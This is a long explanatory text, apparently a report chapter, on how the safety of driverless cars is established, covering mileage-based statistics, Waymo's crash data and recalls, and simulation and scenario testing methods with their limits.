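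That conclusion still holds, though fleets are now much larger than the one they imagined. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports in its safety update *From the road* (2026) that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about sixteen months, but 11 billion would still take more than fifty years. Waymo's cars also drive these miles with paying passengers aboard, so the evidence comes too late to justify releasing them.

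### Earlier results on ultra-reliable software

Software engineers had met this problem long before in aviation, where the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids the need for so much testing.

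They also considered the obvious solution of running several separately written programs together. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in ten billion. But programmers tend to find the same cases hard, and experiments had shown that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. To confirm that joint failures are that rare, engineers would have to run the tests that the second program was supposed to make unnecessary. The same objection applies when the maker of a driverless car multiplies the failure rates of its camera and its radar to estimate how often both will fail.

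Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after seeing a program run for t hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another year. To be 95% sure that it will last another year, an observer must first see it run for nineteen years without failing.

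At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 2.7 per ten million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the aviation limit. A large taxi fleet may therefore be able to gather meaningful evidence about deaths within years, while gathering equivalent evidence for an aircraft's flight controls would take far longer than the aircraft stays in service.

### Adding miles to prior confidence

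By the time a car reaches public roads, its makers have reviewed the design and tested it on tracks and in simulators, and they believe it is fairly safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, proposes a way to take this belief into account, called conservative Bayesian inference.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, chiefly a confidence θ that the car meets some engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. Many detailed sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and they use the one that makes the car look worst. If the goal is stricter than the limit p that the car has to meet, and the car has driven n miles without a failure, the worst case puts all of θ exactly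 at ε and all the remaining doubt just above p. The confidence that the car meets the limit is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With the human death rate as the limit, the required miles without a death are as follows:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Goal: ten times safer than human drivers | Goal: twice as safe |
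|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million miles | 943 million miles |
| 50% | 300 million miles | 540 million miles |
| 90% | 76 million miles | 137 million miles |
| 95% | none | none |

Someone who is 90% confident beforehand needs about a seventh of the miles that a sceptic at 10% needs, and someone who is 95% confident needs none. The evidence behind this prior confidence, θ, has to make up for the miles not driven. A manufacturer who is 90% confident that its car is ten times safer than a human driver is making a claim about deaths that occur once in a billion miles, and events that rare do not show up in track tests or design reviews.

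A single death also greatly increases the miles required. The calculation then needs a floor, a rate below which nobody believes the car's true rate could lie. Without a floor, the worst case could assign the favourable part of the prior to a perfect car, which one death would rule out. With a floor at a hundredth of the human rate, prior confidence of 90% and the stricter goal, a single death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to almost 500 million. The ordinary calculation with one death and no prior requires 435 million, so after one death the calculation with a strong prior requires more miles than the one without.

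The method still improves on informal argument, because the developer has to state a prior that other people can dispute. It suits cases where both sides accept the engineering evidence and only want to know how much road driving adds to it, but it cannot settle a dispute about the engineering evidence itself.

### Changing software, new conditions and shared errors

All of these calculations assume that the fleet is a single unchanging machine, that the roads do not change, and that mistakes happen one at a time. Waymo's recalls contradict all three assumptions. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually corrects by sending new software to the cars.

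By July 2025 Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. That autumn its cars began stopping for school buses and then moving off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the cause. Waymo's software had long included a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then wrongly treated the cars as blocking the bus. Only the combination of the old feature and the new predictions produced the behaviour, so the earlier miles contained no warning of it.

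Some of the miles driven on earlier releases should still count towards a new one, since most of the program stays the same. But to know how many, a tester would have to work out how the changes affect the car's behaviour in every situation, and testers count miles because they lack such an analysis. A strict tester would start again from zero with every release. One release was in wide use for about eight weeks, at some two million miles a week. By the rule of three, 16 million miles without a serious injury would support a serious-injury rate below 0.19 per million miles, barely under the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's cities, and would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

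New surroundings cause similar trouble. During severe weather in San Antonio, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded, impassable road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Millions of miles on dry streets in Phoenix give no information about how the cars handle floods. The same is true of snow, which rarely falls in the cities where Waymo has gathered its record.

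Cars in a fleet don't fail independently, because they all run the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into roadworks on freeways. Five such events happened in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, when cars passed signs announcing a closed ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Human drivers make this mistake too, but one driver's error doesn't predict the same error by six strangers later that day.

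Shared errors make a clean record less informative. If failures come in groups of m, the groups arrive at a rate of only r/m per mile, and the rule of three becomes

n ≥ 3m/r

If failures come in groups of seven, the 275 million miles required become 1.9 billion. Fatal crashes may not cluster as tightly as wrong turns into roadworks, but a fleet whose cars all run the same driving software can go a long time without a given kind of failure and then have many at once.

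### Waymo's crash record

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes its crash data with a human benchmark for the same places. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure was 94% in its previous update, which covered 220 million miles through March.

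The counts below follow from the published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
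| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The top row is based on only three crashes, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. The more serious doubts are about the benchmark, because the intervals would not reflect an error in it.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, in a comment Waymo published with its June update, said the company now drives enough miles for direct comparison and praised the consistency of results across cities. However, Waymo made the main choices in this test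 of its own product.

One of these choices is how to account for unreported crashes. Driverless car companies must report every injury crash, but human drivers fail to report 32% of theirs, by a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction comes from national data and may not fit every city. Waymo has no estimate of underreporting for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so it doesn't correct those rates, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

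Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the units differ. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make an ordinary fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

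It is also debatable whether the average driver is the right comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the car explains little of the difference. Crash rates rise late at night, but the traffic estimates are annual averages, so the comparison is not corrected for time of day. Some of Waymo's miles are also driven with nobody inside to be hurt, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount.

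An outside study found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crashes reported from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

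Waymo's results differed widely between cities. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin. A reader would get a very different impression of the same cars from Waymo's figure for injury crashes in San Francisco, which is a 90% reduction. The two San Francisco figures are not directly comparable, because most police-reportable crashes injure nobody and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

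IIHS's main criticism was that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. Crash counts are easy to misread without mileage. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, while its crashes per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

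Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause and suffer far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. They don't establish the same for freeways or for other companies' cars. They also don't show how the next software release will behave, because Waymo pools the miles driven under every release to date, and about a fifth of those miles come from a single quarter, April to June 2026.

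### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the total is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category. That category contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes in the comparison were fatal. The comparison leaves out freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and cases where the company couldn't obtain a police report.

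As a rough comparison, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance at the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about 5.2% of the time, and at most one about 21% of the time. So even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual 5% standard for showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, and a record with one death would fall far short.

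The national rate is also the wrong benchmark. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, but says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference. Its evidence so far is indirect. Its cars obey speed limits and are never driven drunk. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both make fewer deaths likely, though the second depends on how realistic the simulations are. The large drop in serious injuries also suggests fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to injuries might be different for a new kind of driver, and nobody has measured it yet.

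### Recalls and repeated defects

Over the same period Waymo recalled most or all of its fleet five times:

| Recall | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moves off before a stopped school bus has withdrawn its signals | 3,067 | New software, in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | 3,791 | Weather limits and new maps by 20 April; full remedy still in development at the time of the recall |
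| June 2026 | Enters roadworks on freeways | 3,871 | New software, in all cars by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Enters and continues along closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; full remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | Stops obeying an officer's signal when traffic blocks the view | 4,488 | New software by 6 November |

The last defect became known after a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The other defects drew attention mainly because they kept recurring.

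Waymo had good reason to think it had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses, because its engineers had found the cause of the problem and tested a correction. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district said five of them came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, are much stronger evidence, because every car had the new software by then.

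In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the correction had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The regulator has not yet determined whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones, which would mean the correction failed, or a different cause, which would mean the software mishandles school buses in more than one way.

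Waymo had a similar problem with floods. All its cars had the weather limits and new maps by 20 April, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On freeways, the fault recurred twice after Waymo tried to correct it. After the events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. The seven cars in the Bay Area then drove into roadworks in May. Waymo stopped freeway driving, installed new software and began to resume on 25 June. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, lists eight more events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, and three days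 later three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn events.

### How a low average and a repeated defect can both be real

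A fleet's overall crash rate is a weighted sum. Each kind of situation contributes the number of times the fleet meets it per million miles, multiplied by the chance that it ends in a crash. A situation the fleet seldom meets therefore adds little to the total, even if the car handles it badly.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes, which is about Waymo's rate. It also meets 10,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 100 of them. If one in 200 of these passes injures a child, the expected number of injuries from this defect is 0.5. That adds less than 1% to the injury crash total, far too little to detect statistically, even though the cars break a law that protects children at one in every hundred stopped buses.

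Waymo's real violations added nothing to its crash rate. The company identified 12 citations from the defect behind the December recall and no collisions. But twelve violations without a collision are weak evidence that the behaviour is harmless. The failure-free formula, applied to violations instead of miles, shows at 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of such violations end in a collision. The freeway events are missing from the average because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

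The low average is also real, and it comes from situations that fleets meet all the time. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and a careful driver can do less to prevent those when the car behind fails to stop. A driver that never gets tired and looks in every direction at once will avoid many ordinary crashes, but these abilities don't help it interpret an unusual arrangement of cones.

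People who cite the average crash rate and people who cite the recalls are often answering different questions. The average helps show whether a city has fewer injuries with driverless taxis than without them. A parent whose child rides a school bus, or a worker in a closed lane, has reason to ask about the risk in that one situation. California's regulator acted before a worker was hit. Whether driving better than humans overall is good enough for these people depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined from a crash rate.

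Crash counts also leave out how a crash happened. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. This counts as one pedestrian crash in the data, whoever was to blame. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driving cautiously enough given the children nearby.

Tests for a specific defect should count encounters with the situation that triggers it. To show that its cars now wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, all with the corrected software. Eight months without a citation could include more encounters than that or far fewer. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Testing Peña's claim that the cars do better than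 human drivers around school buses would require the same kind of count for both, including the many human violations that nobody records.

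## How scenario tests and driving simulators work

In a simulator, a car can meet thousands of stopped school buses in a night without putting a child at risk. Testers can also decide how often each situation comes up, which they can't do on the road. But they have to specify which situations exist, how common each one is in real traffic and how other road users behave. If they get any of this wrong, the risk estimate will be wrong.

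### From an operational design domain to a test case

Testers first divide the operational design domain into types of scenario, such as following another car or meeting a pedestrian. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, and *Part II: Assessment Results* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The domain was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain. The researchers chose 14 types of scenario, including the cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves in front of the test car.

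Each type then needs parameters. Liu and colleagues describe a cut-in by two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The other car holds its speed and doesn't react, so these numbers determine the whole case. To find out which values are common, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic.

Most real cut-ins are harmless, so they graded the possible cases by how hard the test car would have to brake. A car closing at speed v on another car a distance d ahead must slow down by at least

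a = v² / 2d

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, the braking needed is 2.5 m/s², which is moderate. At a gap of 5 metres it is 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road. Liu and colleagues left out cases that need hardly any braking and cases that need more than human drivers have ever managed. They chose 36 of the rest, spaced more closely where the braking is harder, and ran each one three times because the outcome can vary between runs.

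### Scoring the runs and adding up the risk

Testers count collisions and also measure how close each run came to one, because a count alone doesn't distinguish a car that stops with ten metres to spare from one that stops with ten centimetres. Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, which gives the number of seconds before they collide if neither changes speed. Testers usually record its lowest value in the run. For paths that cross, they use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it.

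Autoware never hit the pedestrian in 150 simulated runs at a crosswalk. In 140 runs, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. In six others, it drove through less than a second after the pedestrian had gone. A pass/fail result would not have shown this difference.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as the average failure rate over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. For crashes per mile, this is the same weighted sum as in a fleet's road record, found by multiplying each scenario type's encounters per mile by the chance of a crash in each encounter and adding the results. If another vehicle cuts in front of the car once every ten miles, and the car crashes in one of every million cut-ins, cut-ins add one crash per ten million miles. The encounter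 rate comes from traffic records and the chance of a crash from the simulator.

### Random sampling, search and importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a chance of failure is to draw cases at random, as often as they occur in traffic, and count the failures. With n runs and a failure probability p, the standard error is about 1/√(np) of the estimate. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the car fails once in a million runs. Rare failures thus make testing slow in a simulator as well as on the road. Liu and colleagues needed 936 hours on several cloud servers to simulate about 3,500 laps of a small town. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

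A search for failures is much faster. The search program runs a case, uses the score to change the parameters so that the cars come closer together, and repeats. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) applied this approach to Apollo, the driving program of the Chinese company Baidu, in scenarios reconstructed from real crashes. The search covered 97% of the crash cases and covered dangerous cases much better than random testing did. Engineers can use such a search to find defects to fix, but not to estimate how often those defects will matter, because hundreds of the crashes it finds may be versions of one very rare event.

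Importance sampling finds failures quickly and still gives a probability. Testers draw cases from an artificial distribution q, in which dangerous cases are common, and correct for this afterwards. A case x that has probability P(x) in real traffic gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated chance of failure is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs. Suppose q produces the failure in one run out of ten, and every failing case has the same weight:

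| | Random sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in each run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/100,000 |
| Runs for a 10% standard error | 100 million | 900 |
| Failures among those runs | 100, give or take 10 | 90, give or take 9 |
| Estimated chance of failure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Equal weights are the best case. In a long drive, the weight is the product of one ratio for each step at which testers changed another vehicle's behaviour. If each ratio can vary by a factor of two, the weights can differ by a factor of a million over 20 steps. A few heavily weighted failures then dominate the estimate, and the test needs many more runs.

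### When the sampling distribution misses a kind of failure

Now suppose the one-in-a-million failure is really two failures. The car mishandles a certain cut-in 0.6 times per million runs, and it fails to stop for a child who steps out from behind a van 0.4 times per million. If the testers designed q only for cut-ins and the child never appears in the simulated runs, the estimate settles at 0.6 per million. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct it, and the reported error of 10% doesn't account for the missing 40% of the risk.

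It hardly helps if q includes the child only very rarely. If q produces that failure once in a million runs, the weights are correct and the estimate is right on average. But a test of 900 runs has a 99.9% chance of never producing the failure, and the estimate will then again be about 0.6 per million. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 0.4 raises the estimate to more than 400 times the true value. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of runs needed only for failures that a person or program predicted.

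### Accelerated testing with virtual traffic

In traffic, many vehicles each choose an action at every moment, so nobody can work out a good q by hand. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a *Nature* study in which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained virtual drivers to produce dangerous situations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. Such a program learns very little from ordinary traffic, because for long stretches everyone drives sensibly. Their method, which they call dense reinforcement learning, removes those stretches from the training data and keeps the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light.

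The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, one built like a town and the other like a highway, and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The university says the method cut the test miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of ten thousand. Reported gains range from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. These figures measure how quickly the test reaches a given precision. They don't show that the virtual drivers make the mistakes real drivers make.

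Liu's group has since built this into a complete test. At each moment, their program considers every manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make and calculates

criticality = (probability that a human driver does this) × (probability that it causes a crash)

The program picks the vehicle with the highest total, makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and leaves the rest of the traffic alone. The second probability is a guess, because the testers treat the car's software as a black box and use a model of a human driver in its place. If the car has a weakness that human drivers don't share, the program does not target it, and the weakness will appear only about as often as in ordinary traffic.

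Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles in this test, roughly a thousand times the human rate. In the separate test with fixed scenarios, where a single collision means failure, it passed 6 of the 14 types. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 71% |
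| Another vehicle turns left | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 3% |

These percentages are much higher than they would be on a real street, because the testers chose mostly difficult cases.

Autoware crashes too often to show the method's main advantage. At its crash rate, random driving would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as an average human driver would need 33 million miles. The acceleration matters for a car that safe, but Liu and colleagues didn't run this test on one. They did test a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a track, with robot platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all five cases in each of two scenarios. Even if they had drawn those cases at random,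 five passes in a scenario would rule out only failure rates above 45%. They present the track tests as a demonstration that the procedure works with real vehicles.

### Four open-source autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculate the hard cases instead of sampling them. They divide driving into three situations: following a road, merging into traffic and crossing a junction. Each critical test involves the car under test, a second car whose path it may cross, and a third car further along its route. The researchers use the cars' braking and acceleration to work out the distances at which the test car can only just go ahead safely, and they place their test cases around that boundary. Every case has a safe solution, so a crash can't be attributed to an impossible situation.

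Tests of Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots supplied with two simulators, Carla and LGSVL, found major defects in all four. The defects included accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules.

Apollo's results show that dangerous conditions can be so narrow that a random test could easily miss them. In one set of tests, Apollo had to merge from a standstill, which calculations showed it could do safely if the arriving car was at least 59.5 metres away. With that car 90 metres away and plenty of room ahead, Apollo waited, then pulled out just as the other car reached the merging point, and hit its side. It merged safely when the other car started further away. In lane changes at 10 metres per second, Li and colleagues tried more than 850 combinations of distances. All 15 accidents happened with the arriving car exactly 60 metres away, and none happened at 55 or 65.

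Li and colleagues argue that a few tests can stand in for many, because an autopilot that passes the most critical cases will also pass the easier ones. This holds for a sensibly designed autopilot but not for Apollo, which crashed at 90 metres, a distance that should have been easier than 59.5. At a lower speed, it changed lanes safely with the car ahead at 35 metres but failed at both 30 and 40.

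These results also weaken the confidence figures in the Michigan tests. Liu and colleagues chose their cases to reach 95% confidence on each scenario type, assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% therefore describes how well the chosen cases cover the range of possibilities if the car's behaviour changes gradually between them, which Apollo's does not.

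Both groups gave the driving software the positions of surrounding objects directly. This is a reasonable way to test the software's decisions, but it leaves out the cameras and the trained network that interprets their images, the component engineers find hardest to specify or prove correct.

### Learned world models as simulators

A simulator that tests the vision system must produce the images a camera would record. One method reconstructs a real street from recordings, but the images get worse when the simulated car leaves the path that the recording car took. Developers have therefore turned to learned world models, which are neural networks trained on video that generate the next camera image after each action the car takes. These share only a name with the mathematical world models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI. A simulator built this way is itself a learning-enabled system that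 needs validation.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents one such model and tests four versions of driving software in 501 scenes of 20 seconds each. Their ranking by number of incidents was the same as in NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. This does not fully support NVIDIA's conclusion that the world model is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the comparison was with another simulator and counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of the recorded path. Three of the four versions were also the same driving model with different numbers of cameras (four, two and one), and even a crude simulator might show that a car drives worse with fewer cameras. The generated video also gets less realistic with time. On a standard measure of difference from real video, the score for the best version of the world model rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last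 five, where a higher score means a greater difference.

The Chinese car maker Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving software both in its simulator and on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the versions ranked the same in both for two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a high score in the simulator goes with few faults on the road. This is the right comparison, but with only six versions, the 95% interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.24. Xiaomi was also testing its own product. Other developers publish less. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions that internal road testers noticed better driving after training in the simulator, but gives no road-test figures.

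### Checking a simulator against the real world

A simulator that ranks two versions of the software correctly can help a developer choose between them. To estimate crashes per mile, it must also get the frequency of failures right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, finds differences between simulated and real tests in the sensors, the surroundings, the behaviour of other road users and the vehicle's own motion and timing. Testers can check most of these separately.

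To check simulated sensor data, developers show the driving software a real image and a simulated image of the same scene and compare its decisions. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the position the software planned for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and it made the same choice between going and stopping in 99.0% of images. Comparing decisions is more useful than asking whether the images look alike, because a difference that no person would notice can still change what a network does.

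To check simulated vehicle motion, testers drive a real car on a track and record its steering, braking and path. They then give the simulated car the same steering and braking commands and see whether it follows the same path and stops in the same place. Small timing errors matter because, at 30 mph, a brake that responds a tenth of a second late adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance.

Other road users are harder to check because nobody can replay a real driver's reaction to a car that behaved differently, so testers compare overall patterns. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares the simulated and recorded distributions of time to collision, acceleration and relative speed for 1,715 moving vehicles. Liu and colleagues compared crash rates and found 2.93 crashes per million miles for their simulated human drivers and 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. But they had adjusted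 how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. They had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

Testers can also replace parts of the simulation with real equipment, one at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four set-ups on a small model car indoors, from pure software to fully real driving. Pure simulation simplified both the car's motion and what it sensed. Mixed reality, which combines a real car with virtual elements, made the sensing more realistic and remained safe.

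### Why agreement on ordinary cases does not settle rare ones

*Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (2025) describes how a US Army research centre checks its simulator, first component by component and then as a whole. Song, Gates and Fairley hold that a model validated in normal conditions can be extended to rain, fog and dust. Checking components first is sensible, but the extension needs its own evidence. A simulated camera can match a real one perfectly in clear air without modelling how fog scatters light, and more tests in clear air would not reveal the omission.

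Agreement on 99% of images is also too low to show that a simulator catches rare failures. If the car fails once in a million images, the simulator could miss every failure and still agree 99% of the time. Even 99.99% agreement would allow a hundred times as many disagreements as there are failures.

There is also little data from which to learn rare human behaviour. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use limited crash records to train simulated road users to move smoothly from normal driving into risky behaviour. This produces more varied dangerous situations, but they may not occur at realistic rates, and the weights in importance sampling depend on those rates. He and colleagues warn that simulation can underestimate risk for this reason.

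Testers can check rare cases directly, though only a few at a time. When the simulator predicts a crash, they can stage it on a track with a dummy to see whether the prediction was a false alarm. They can also recreate a real crash in the simulator to see whether the car crashes again. The second check matters more because it can reveal dangers missing from the simulator, but testers can only do it after a real crash.

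### Coverage and the scenarios nobody listed

Testers use a coverage criterion to decide when they have run enough cases. They can measure how many scenario types they have tried, how much of each parameter's range, or how many combinations of road, weather and traffic. Liu and colleagues used crash records, and the crash types behind their 14 scenarios made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. The scenarios therefore leave out more than a third of the reported crashes. They also leave out mistakes that only a machine would make, because the records are of crashes by human drivers.

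Some test suites come with a guarantee that every faulty program will fail at least one test. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) call such suites complete. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, they show how to build one for the controller of a driverless freight train, by grouping inputs that should produce the same response and testing a representative of each group. The guarantee depends on assumptions, such as a maximum number of internal states, which engineers can confirm by analysing the source code. They can do this for a controller that chooses between accelerating, coasting and braking by written rules, but not for a trained vision network. Eder and colleagues add that simulated tests count towards certification only if someone justifies the simulator as a replica of the real system.

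Testers can roughly estimate how much a list of scenarios leaves out. Suppose they sort 50,000 recorded traffic events into types and find 25 types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 25/50,000, or one in 2,000. A car that meets ten events per mile would meet a new type about every 200 miles. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new event will be, and it only works if the people sorting the events notice when one is of a new type.

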